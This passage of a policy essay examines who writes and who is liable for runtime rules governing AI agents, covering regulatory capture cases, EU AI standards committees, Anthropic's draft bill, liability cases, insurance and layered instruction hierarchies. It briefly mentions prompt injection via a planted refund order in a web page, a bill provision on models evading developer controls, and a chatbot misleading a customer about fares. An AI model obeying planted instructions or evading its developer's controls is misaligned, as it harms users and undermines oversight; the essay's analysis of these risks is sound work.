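In the storage example, the pressure would probably come from the vendor's own sales department, which wants the security team's rules to favour the vendor's product. To meet the stricter test, a critic would have to show that the competing services are no riskier and find something like an internal message that reveals the motive. Customers rarely see such messages, but they can check whether the rule treats the vendor's service more leniently than a similar one.

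An operator can loosen rules that cost it sales and tighten rules that save it money. A shop might let its agent sell upgrades without limit but require two approvals before it cancels a subscription. The shop never promised to serve anyone else's interests, so "capture" isn't quite the right word. It fits better when a law relies on the operator's rules to protect other people, as the SEC's Market Access Rule relies on limits that brokers choose.

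Regulators are vulnerable to capture because they need to learn from the firms they regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that technology companies supply much of the expertise lawmakers seek and have their own interests at stake. It considers AI regulation especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, firms know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that capture need not involve corruption, and that the pressure can also come from outside the AI industry. For example, lawyers might press for a rule that a lawyer must approve every contract an agent drafts, and their income would depend on that rule.

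A standards committee may fill up with people whose employers can afford to send them. A large vendor can easily send someone to meetings for several years, but a company with a dozen employees can't spare anyone.

### A letter about boilers

Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies have misused industry bodies. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) involved a rule for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. The society, ASME, published the rule in a safety code that most states had adopted as law. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that had a built-in time delay.

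A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the rule. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped prepare a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage Hydrolevel's customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

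The Court held ASME liable under antitrust law by six votes to three, even though the society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers believed the letter because the volunteers appeared to speak for ASME. The majority also expected liability to make standards bodies supervise their volunteers more carefully.

The case, in which nobody changed the text of the boiler code, is a warning about industry bodies and particularly about how they interpret their rules. A body that publishes a standard for agents will also get questions about what it means, such as whether a certain policy engine satisfies a requirement to check tool calls. If an employee of a competing vendor drafts the answer, the standard can harm the engine's vendor even if its text is fair.

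### A vote decided by new members

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) is also a warning about industry bodies, but here the problem was the vote on the text. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical wiring code that many US governments adopt. The code approved steel tubing for protecting wires. Indian Head, which made plastic tubing, proposed adding it to the code, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. The proposal then needed a majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

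Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote against plastic. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel tubing, brought 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that made no electrical products, and a sales director's wife. The steel group directed its voters by walkie-talkie and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken its rules.

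Allied Tube argued that its campaign deserved the protection that US law gives to lobbying a government. The Court disagreed by seven votes to two, because the association was a private body whose unelected members had financial interests in the result. A company may present evidence and argue hard for its position, but it risks antitrust liability if it packs such a body with voters who share its interest in shutting out a competitor.

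The association now lets people vote at its meetings only after 180 days of membership. That would stop a last-minute recruiting drive, but a company that plans a year ahead could still bring its own voters.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's case is a warning to regulators that let a vendor approve its own work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, has long relied on manufacturers' employees for some of that work because it lacks the staff to do it all. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved many of its designs on the FAA's behalf.

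Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on the two flights that crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The employees who acted for the FAA still worked for Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey that a US House committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

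Delegation explains only part of the failure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The FAA group they misled was deciding how much training pilots would need, so keeping that decision inside the agency didn't protect against false information. But an agency that had done more of the technical work might have noticed something was wrong. Congress now requires the FAA to approve the employees a manufacturer chooses to do this work on the agency's behalf.

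The US Defense Department avoids part of this problem by testing the security guides that vendors draft. But when a vendor has no documents, the department accepts a signed letter, which is closer to what went wrong at Boeing.

### Seventeen experts on AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), the best-known study of capture in AI policy, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked them what would count as capture in US policy on general-purpose AI, which companies were influencing that policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that promotes some goals at the expense of others.

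Fifteen of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' management of information. Agenda-setting could affect runtime rules if, for example, vendors got regulators to focus on how to certify policy engines and ignore how strict the default limits should be.

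These numbers measure how many experts raised each method, not how often the method changed a policy. Seventeen interviews also can't establish that any particular rule departed from the public interest. The study wasn't designed to meet Carpenter and Moss's test and doesn't meet it, but it is useful for knowing what to look for.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The clearest evidence on who attends comes from JTC 21, the European committee writing technical standards for the AI Act. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run it. Its standards will cover duties including logging and human oversight, so they could determine what a bank has to record about its loan agent. Once the European Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the duties it covers.

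The standards bodies don't publish a list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to reconstruct one, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
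| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list. The Commission put the total number of experts at over 200, so the list is incomplete, and people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical.

In February 2026, the European Commission gave a different account of the committee's makeup in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The reply doesn't break down the figure or give the number of experts who responded. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

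Both counts could be roughly right. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the non-industry share of Corporate Europe Observatory's list would rise from 45% to 62%. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell how many were really independent.

Headcounts also don't show who has influence. National delegations cast the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. This resembles what the steel companies did, although a head of delegation has to present the position the national members agreed on.

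Drafting a standard may matter more than voting on it. An officer of one national committee estimated that no more than five people write the standards. Work often begins with a request for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point. Complying costs a company little if the final standard resembles what it already does.

A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, shows both the influence of large technology companies and a limit on it. According to an expert who took part, large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt the standard for the AI Act's quality management duty. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also editing the European version. The Commission found it unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety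 and fundamental rights.

The argument delayed the standards by over a year, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted the delay. They offered no proof of intent, and the disagreement about risk was real.

CEN and CENELEC replied to the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness. Anyone can also comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, as with every European standard. But their rules keep working documents internal, and their code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about who else took part.

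The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of the standards. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Because the inquiry examined the Commission's supervision, it didn't settle whether companies dominate the committee. On the evidence so far, companies have an advantage in numbers and money, but nobody has shown that they shifted a final standard away from the public interest.

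### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill covers the release and use of powerful models, not runtime rules for agents, but it is a rare chance to see the exact text a vendor wanted a regulator to apply.

A draft AI safety bill that Anthropic reportedly pitched to Congress would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment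 didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. Hashim argued that the draft could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it might prevent stronger regulation later. To Hashim, the text read as though Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

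Anthropic replied that the bill put proposals it had publicly advocated since June into legal language. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what those ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that people in Congress take a circulated bill as a statement of what a company wants. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

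The draft is good evidence that a vendor tried to shape the law it would have to obey. It isn't yet evidence of capture, because Congress hasn't adopted it. Critics also infer the vendor's motive from the text, but people who care about safety can disagree about when a government should be able to block a model. The episode is still a reason to ask who first drafted any rule for agents, even one passed by a legislature.

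### Whether industry has to be in the room

The usual argument for letting companies sit on these committees is that nobody else knows enough. The European Commission used this argument to reject conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. Such rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge.

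This is a serious argument, since a committee without vendors might write a rule that no policy engine could apply. But it justifies hearing from companies, not giving them a majority of the votes. The Supreme Court made much the same distinction between presenting evidence and packing a meeting with supporters.

The line is harder to keep when the experts also write the draft. A vendor's engineer may sincerely believe that the company's method is the best, and the other members may have no way to check. A committee therefore needs some members who understand the technology but don't work for anyone selling it, and somebody has to pay them.

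### Remedies and the evidence for them

Many standards bodies try to balance votes among interest groups. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits US standards bodies, has traditionally advised that no single interest group should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, corporations would exceed that share on the European committee even without the consultants. A limit on each group would have made the steel companies' plan much harder to carry out. Such a limit works only if members must disclose who employs or pays them. There is little research comparing the standards that balanced and unbalanced committees produce.

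Researchers have tested open drafts more thoroughly, and the results are discouraging. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined about 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them. Only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses sent a larger share of the comments. Anyone can object to a published draft, but companies are the most likely to have somebody who can read it closely and answer in detail.

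Openness can still help when critics are well informed and motivated. Within days of its bill's publication, Anthropic promised to revise it, and the SEC closed a gap in its trading rule after receiving nine letters about the gap. Drafts of runtime rules may attract fewer such critics, since a threshold in a configuration file is less interesting than a bill about catastrophes.

The EU pays for some public-interest participation. Each year it gives an average of about €1.37 million to a consumer group, €833,000 to an environmental group and €366,000 to the European trade union confederation for their work on standards of all kinds, and €1.65 million to Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms. The money has clearly increased participation. The consumer group has experts in every working group on AI, and SBS chairs the one that handles risk management. But none of the four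 has a vote, and it is unclear how much they have changed the standards.

In October the Commission proposed replacing the EU's law on standardisation. The proposal adds transparency and inclusivity requirements, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026). SBS and two other business groups want it to go further. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) calls for stronger representation of small firms. SBS would benefit from this, but small firms are also the operators least able to write their own rules for agents.

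A published history would list every change to a rule, who proposed it, who employed that person and what reason they gave. There seems to be no good study of whether such histories prevent capture, but they would take little effort to keep and would supply the evidence that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Hydrolevel's customers might have given the letter less weight if it had carried the names of its drafter and the company that helped prepare the question. Anthropic lets anyone print the default rules for Claude Code's auto mode, so outsiders can compare versions, but a comparison doesn't show who wanted a change or why.

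Outside review has the best evidence behind it, as long as the reviewer doesn't depend on the company under review. The strongest study is of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected some factories for a different system, in which a randomly chosen auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that somebody might repeat the measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

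The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But it suggests the payment rule in Anthropic's draft bill is too weak. An evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want the client to hire them again next year, as the auditors in Gujarat presumably did under the old system.

A similar arrangement could work for the parts of an agent's rules that a tester can measure. A second tester could repeat the attempt to get a forbidden refund, just as a second inspector could test a factory's chimney again. It would be much harder to recheck a judgement that a vendor's rule treats competing storage services fairly, because two honest reviewers might disagree about how risky those services are.

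## Who pays when a rule fails

An independent tester can find a faulty rule, but that doesn't repay anyone who has already lost money. Liability determines who must compensate the person harmed. Accountability is a separate duty to explain what went wrong and correct it, so a company can accept one and refuse the other.

Jake Moffatt booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website had said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. When Moffatt complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline still wouldn't refund the difference in fare.

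### A forged roofing bill

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its customers' household bills. A fraudster sends a forged bill for roof repairs, and the agent pays it with $4,800 of a customer's money. The company had kept the agent vendor's default rule, which allows payments under $5,000 without a person's approval. The industry standard that the company follows lists human approval as optional. The regulator requires "effective" oversight but sets no dollar threshold. The fraudster has disappeared, so the customer can only try to recover the money from the company, the vendor, the industry body or the regulator.

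The company is the easiest to sue because the customer has a contract with it. The customer could claim that the company broke a promise to handle the money carefully or was negligent.

Blaming the agent probably won't help a company avoid liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one page against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

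The case is a weak precedent. As Business Law Today points out, it isn't a court decision. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so a company that produced a clear limit on its liability might do better. But the customer with the forged bill has a simpler complaint than Moffatt did, which is that the agent sent the customer's money to a criminal. Moffatt had to prove reasonable reliance on wrong information.

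California's AB 316 rules out a similar argument by statute. A defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill, and her office announced its signing in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to vendors as well as operators.

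Mondaq describes the ban as narrow. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The bill-paying company could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen such a convincing forgery, or that the vendor was mostly at fault because of its $5,000 default. The customer still has to prove the rest of the claim.

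### Claims against the vendor

The customer probably has no contract with the vendor. In the US, that usually rules out a negligence claim for a purely financial loss, under the economic loss rule. The claim would be much easier if the agent had injured the customer or damaged the house.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier to sue vendors for some kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes the victim, and a mistake by the operator doesn't reduce that amount.

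Several provisions suit runtime rules well. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as a policy engine's is, a court deciding whether it was defective must consider any failure to do so. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. A vendor that keeps shipping rule packs therefore remains responsible for them.

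However, the customer with the forged bill would still get nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover money paid to a fraudster. Individuals can claim compensation only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the property is used only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The directive would help someone whose agent deleted the family photographs, but not people on a leaked customer list, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt the data.

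The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. European victims of purely financial loss mostly have to rely on national law.

The vendor may also have made its rules free to use. Microsoft releases its toolkit under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is" and disclaims the authors' liability. That makes it hard for the company that pays the bill to recover its losses from Microsoft. The customer never accepted the licence, so it may not block the customer's claim, but the economic loss rule probably would. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software only when it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Firewall rules maintained by volunteers would probably be exempt. Microsoft's toolkit is a less clear case, because Microsoft gives it away but sells other services for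 agents.

### Mobley v. Workday

US discrimination law may offer a more direct way to hold the vendor liable. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes the case of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, who applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

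The statutes cover an employer's "agent", which in law means a person or company that acts on another's behalf. In July 2024 the judge declined to dismiss the claim that Workday's software had discriminatory effects. As alleged, the software was helping to make the decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

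One objection to treating Workday as an employer's agent is that a legal agent normally works under the control of the party that appointed it, and employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its decisions. Chang answers that the employer only needs the right to control the work, even if it rarely uses that right. Employers can switch off features, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. Workday also argues that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, which said courts should no longer defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, undermines an earlier decision on which the age claim depends. Chang thinks the theory that Workday is an agent would survive a similar challenge because it is based on the words of the statute and long-established common law.

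The case is ongoing. In June 2026, according to FMG Law, the court let disability claims proceed on the allegation that Workday's software may use signs such as employment gaps, which can be related to illness. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

The statutes concern employment, so the customer with the forged bill can't use them. But the judge's distinction would matter a great deal for runtime rules if other courts adopted it. An engine that enforces a limit chosen by the company only applies the company's criteria, whereas a classifier that judges whether a bill looks genuine is much closer to what Workday's software allegedly did. Vendors might then prefer to leave every judgement to the operator, even those the vendor is better placed to make.

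### Delta's losses

A large operator can try to recover its losses from the vendor. Stempel (2025) reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* that Delta put its losses from CrowdStrike's faulty rule update in July 2024 at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed much of Delta's lawsuit to proceed, including a gross negligence claim. Delta says testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The judge also let a computer trespass claim proceed because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

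CrowdStrike's lawyer expects its contract with Delta to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars", which would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to gross negligence, so Delta's recovery may depend on proving that claim. In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. CrowdStrike had also offered settlements to some other customers, but it called the total immaterial and expected insurance to cover all of it.

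Delta's passengers did worse against CrowdStrike, which announced that a federal court had dismissed their lawsuit. The court ruled that federal law overrides state-law claims about airline services, even when passengers sue a supplier instead of the airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. A separate lawsuit against Delta, by passengers who said it had refused them full refunds, survived an early challenge in 2025. Like the customer with the forged bill, the passengers had a better chance against the company they had paid.

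### When the standard itself is negligent

The customer could also blame the industry body for making human approval optional. Courts have disagreed about such claims, even against the same defendant.

William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. Blood banks didn't yet have a direct test for the virus. In January 1983 a federal task force had recommended asking donors whether they belonged to high-risk groups, and testing blood for signs of other conditions common among people at risk of AIDS, such as past hepatitis B. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for most of the industry, objected that these measures were unnecessary and too expensive, and would waste too much blood.

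In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a jury verdict against the association by six votes to one. The jury had found the association negligent for not recommending the substitute test and 30% responsible for the harm, so it owed $405,000 of the $1.35 million in damages. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's transfusion had testified that the association's standards "were basically the Bible of the blood center" and that the blood bank would have used the test if the association had recommended it.

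The association argued that it deserved immunity like a public agency's. The court refused because no law had created the association, it represented an industry with a large financial interest in the rules, and it didn't answer to the public. The dissenting judge thought the association's role in regulating blood banks was close enough to a government's that it should be liable only if it had acted in bad faith.

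The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), a case about a transfusion given in December 1984, less than four months after Snyder's. A child who had developed AIDS sued the same association and lost. The court decided that the association owed the child no duty of care, mainly because of doubts about how foreseeable the harm was, according to Reed Smith (2000). It added that even if a duty existed, the association hadn't breached it.

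Even under the New Jersey decision, the customer with the forged bill would have a difficult case. They would need to show that the industry body should have known approval was necessary, and that the company would have required approval if the standard had. No standard for agents yet has authority close to the blood association's. AIUC looks more like the association than OWASP does, because AIUC certifies agents. A court might also be less willing to extend the decision to a loss of $4,800 than to a fatal disease.

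### Why regulators rarely pay

The customer has almost no chance of getting money from the regulator. In the US, people can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it, and Congress has kept the government's immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement. Choosing to require "effective" oversight instead of approval for every payment above $1,000 is clearly such a decision.

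The government's immunity doesn't protect officials who ignore a specific instruction. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family proceed with a claim after their child caught polio from a vaccine. They said the government had licensed the vaccine without test data its own rules required. A similar claim might work against a regulator that approved a payment agent without doing the testing the law required. EU countries can owe compensation for serious breaches of EU law, but breaching a vague rule is unlikely to qualify.

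The usual reason for this immunity is that officials would otherwise avoid difficult decisions. Legislators and the courts can still hold a regulator accountable by making it explain or change a rule, but this doesn't return the $4,800.

### Whether following the rules is a defence

The company will probably say it did what everyone else in the business does. The best-known answer to this defence comes from a 1932 US case, *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. A radio weather forecast would have warned the crews to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

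By the same reasoning, a court could find a $5,000 limit careless even if most bill-paying companies used it. The customer would have a good argument if the company could easily have added a check, such as asking a person to approve the first payment to any new account. Industry custom still counts as evidence, though, and a company that had done less than its competitors would have a much weaker defense.

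Courts give some professions more protection. The California Court of Appeal (1993) judged a blood bank by the care that other blood banks ordinarily took. According to one opinion in the child's case, courts have often cleared blood banks that followed the association's guidelines (California Court of Appeal). This can leave a victim with nobody to sue, because the blood bank followed the standard and the association owed the patient no duty. Courts could create the same gap for AI agents by treating compliance with a private standard as proof of care.

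Obeying a regulation is usually only a partial defence too. Most US courts treat a regulation as a minimum, so breaking it can establish negligence, but following it doesn't rule negligence out. The EU directive is stricter with vendors, who escape liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. A law that required "effective" oversight wouldn't protect a vendor that chose a bad limit, because the law didn't require that limit.

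Some US states have gone further by passing safe harbours, laws that reduce or remove liability for those who follow a named standard. Ohio's, passed in 2018, covers lawsuits that blame a data breach on inadequate security. A business has a defence if it has a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework, the CIS controls or ISO's 27000 series. The payment card standard counts only in combination with another framework. When a framework is revised, the business has a year to conform to the new version. The defence doesn't apply to claims for breach of contract.

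Connecticut and Texas offer less protection. In Connecticut, a business that follows a recognised framework avoids punitive damages but still has to compensate the victims. Texas has a similar law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

These laws give companies a reason to adopt a framework before anything goes wrong. They cover data breaches, so they don't apply to the wrongful payment on the forged bill. They might apply when an agent emails the customer list to a stranger, but none of the frameworks specifically requires a rule against outside email after the agent has read the database. The shop could therefore have a complete defence in Ohio without the rule that would have prevented the leak. A safe harbour for agents would be more useful if it required proof that the rules work, for example from a tester who had tried to get a forbidden payment through.

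### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay the customer without a long argument over fault, but ordinary policies are becoming less likely to cover losses caused by AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies. These policies normally cover a business for injuries, property damage and some other harms to outsiders. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some other types of policy that applies to almost any use of AI.

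The bill-paying company's crime insurance might be more likely to cover the loss, but such insurance often covers payments made by an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, and an insurer could dispute whether this includes a deceived AI agent. Claims over ordinary software failures can also be slow. In July 2026, two years after the CrowdStrike outage, United Airlines was still in court with an insurer that said it owed nothing because others had already compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

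Some specialist insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. AIUC planned from the start to combine its standard with audits and insurance. This is promising because an agent's insurer loses money if the standard misses something important.

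Insurers also influence the rules. If an insurer refuses to cover unapproved payments above $1,000, the bill-paying company will probably lower its limit to $1,000. But an insurer needs a record of past losses to know whether $1,000 is better than $2,000, and agents that make payments haven't been in use for long.

### A $40,000 rule

Liability law also affects whether anyone writes a better rule. Suppose a rule that checks new payees would cost $40,000 to write and test, and would save each of 1,000 operators $500 a year in expected losses. The rule would save $500,000 in the first year, so it is worth writing, but no operator would spend $40,000 to save $500 a year.

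The vendor could write it once for everyone. If the vendor bears none of the losses, it saves nothing by doing so. If it bears a share *s*, it saves *s* × $500,000, and the rule pays for itself when:

*s* × $500,000 > $40,000, so *s* > 8%

The required share depends on how many customers the vendor has:

| Vendor's share of the losses | The rule pays for itself above |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 customers |
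| 2% | 4,000 customers |
| 8% | 1,000 customers |
| 50% | 160 customers |
| 100% | 80 customers |

A very large vendor may therefore have enough reason to write good rules even if it bears only a small share of the losses. A vendor with 1,000 customers would not have enough reason if its contract were like CrowdStrike's, which might leave it with less than 2% of a loss like Delta's.

The rule can also be paid for without imposing liability. The vendor could charge each operator $50 and make a profit, while still saving each operator $450. But charging works only if customers can tell a good rule from a bad one before an attack, and most can't. Eighty operators could also share the cost, though each would prefer to let the others pay. A vendor may also write the rule to protect its reputation, but that incentive is weaker when losses are small and scattered and customers don't know which rule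 failed.

The calculation also leaves out losses to strangers who can't sue, which neither the operators nor the vendor would count when deciding how much to spend.

### Should whoever writes the rule bear the loss?

Whoever writes a rule can improve it, so they should have a reason to. The example seems to support making them pay when the rule fails, but making them pay for everything has several problems.

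The author could write rules that are too strict. Suppose the new rule also delays genuine payments, which costs each operator $470 in delays and complaints. Each operator now gains only $30, or $30,000 in total, so the rule isn't worth $40,000. A vendor that bore all the losses from fraud and none of the cost of delays would write it anyway, and might not let operators turn it off.

Making the vendor fully liable would also make operators careless. The bill-paying company can see that a customer lives in a rented flat and has no roof to repair. If the vendor paid for every mistake, the company would have little reason to use that information.

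The most serious objection to liability is that it could stop people from publishing rules at all. Mainiero of Catholic Health, a CrowdStrike customer, told Fortune (2024) that he wouldn't demand more legal liability from vendors, because they might become afraid to send updates.

If only the author of a rule is liable when it fails, a vendor could have a financial reason not to publish a useful rule. Suppose the operators lose $800,000 a year without the new rule and $300,000 with it. A vendor that spends $40,000 on the rule also becomes liable for the remaining $300,000, but it would owe nothing if it published nothing. Not publishing is the sensible business decision, even though the rule would prevent $500,000 in losses a year.

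Vendors have a much better incentive to write rules if they are liable for selling the agent rather than for writing the rule. A vendor responsible for 20% of its agents' losses would owe $160,000 without the rule and $60,000 with it, so a rule that cost $40,000 would save the vendor $100,000 in liability. Volunteers who publish free rules and sell no agents would owe nothing, much as the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software.

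Experience suggests that liability doesn't always stop industry bodies from publishing standards. The blood banks' association still issues standards decades after it lost the Snyder case, and ASME still publishes its boiler code after the Hydrolevel case. But both have members who depend on the standards and help pay for them. A few volunteers who maintain a rule set in their spare time could stop if they faced liability.

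Contracts usually determine how much of an operator's loss the vendor bears. Delta could at least afford to sue over its contract, but a company with a dozen employees usually has to accept the vendor's terms. To make vendors bear a meaningful share, legislators would have to set a minimum that contracts can't reduce, as the EU has done for injuries but not for stolen money.

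## How authorship can be divided, and which rule wins

The rules can have more than one author. A shop that rents an agent and takes card payments already follows rules from its vendor, the card companies, the law and its own managers, even if nobody planned the combination. People who favour shared authorship want to plan how the rules are combined, but they disagree about how to do it.

One way to divide authorship is layering, in which each author writes the rules for one level and leaves some decisions to the level below. Another is write-and-approve, in which industry drafts the rules and a government agency accepts them or sends them back. The most ambitious is a regulatory market, in which the government decides what results it wants and licenses private firms to write rules that achieve them.

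### Layers in a model's instructions

The best-known examples of layering come from two vendors, and both are instructions to a model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, and its late-2025 version has five levels of authority. The top level contains rules that no operator or user can change, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons. Below it are rules that OpenAI can adjust for particular products. Then come the instructions of the operator (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), the user's instructions, and defaults such as tone that either of them can change. For example, a shop that deploys the model can limit it to questions about orders, and a customer can ask for shorter answers but can't lift the shop's limit. Text in a web page or a tool's result has no authority by default, so the model should treat a planted order to issue a refund as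 information and not act on it.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users can adjust it further where the operator allows. The constitution also protects users from operators. A shop may forbid Claude to discuss a topic, but Claude should still tell customers that it can't help with it, so they can look elsewhere. Claude should also scrutinise requests to loosen a default more than requests to tighten one.

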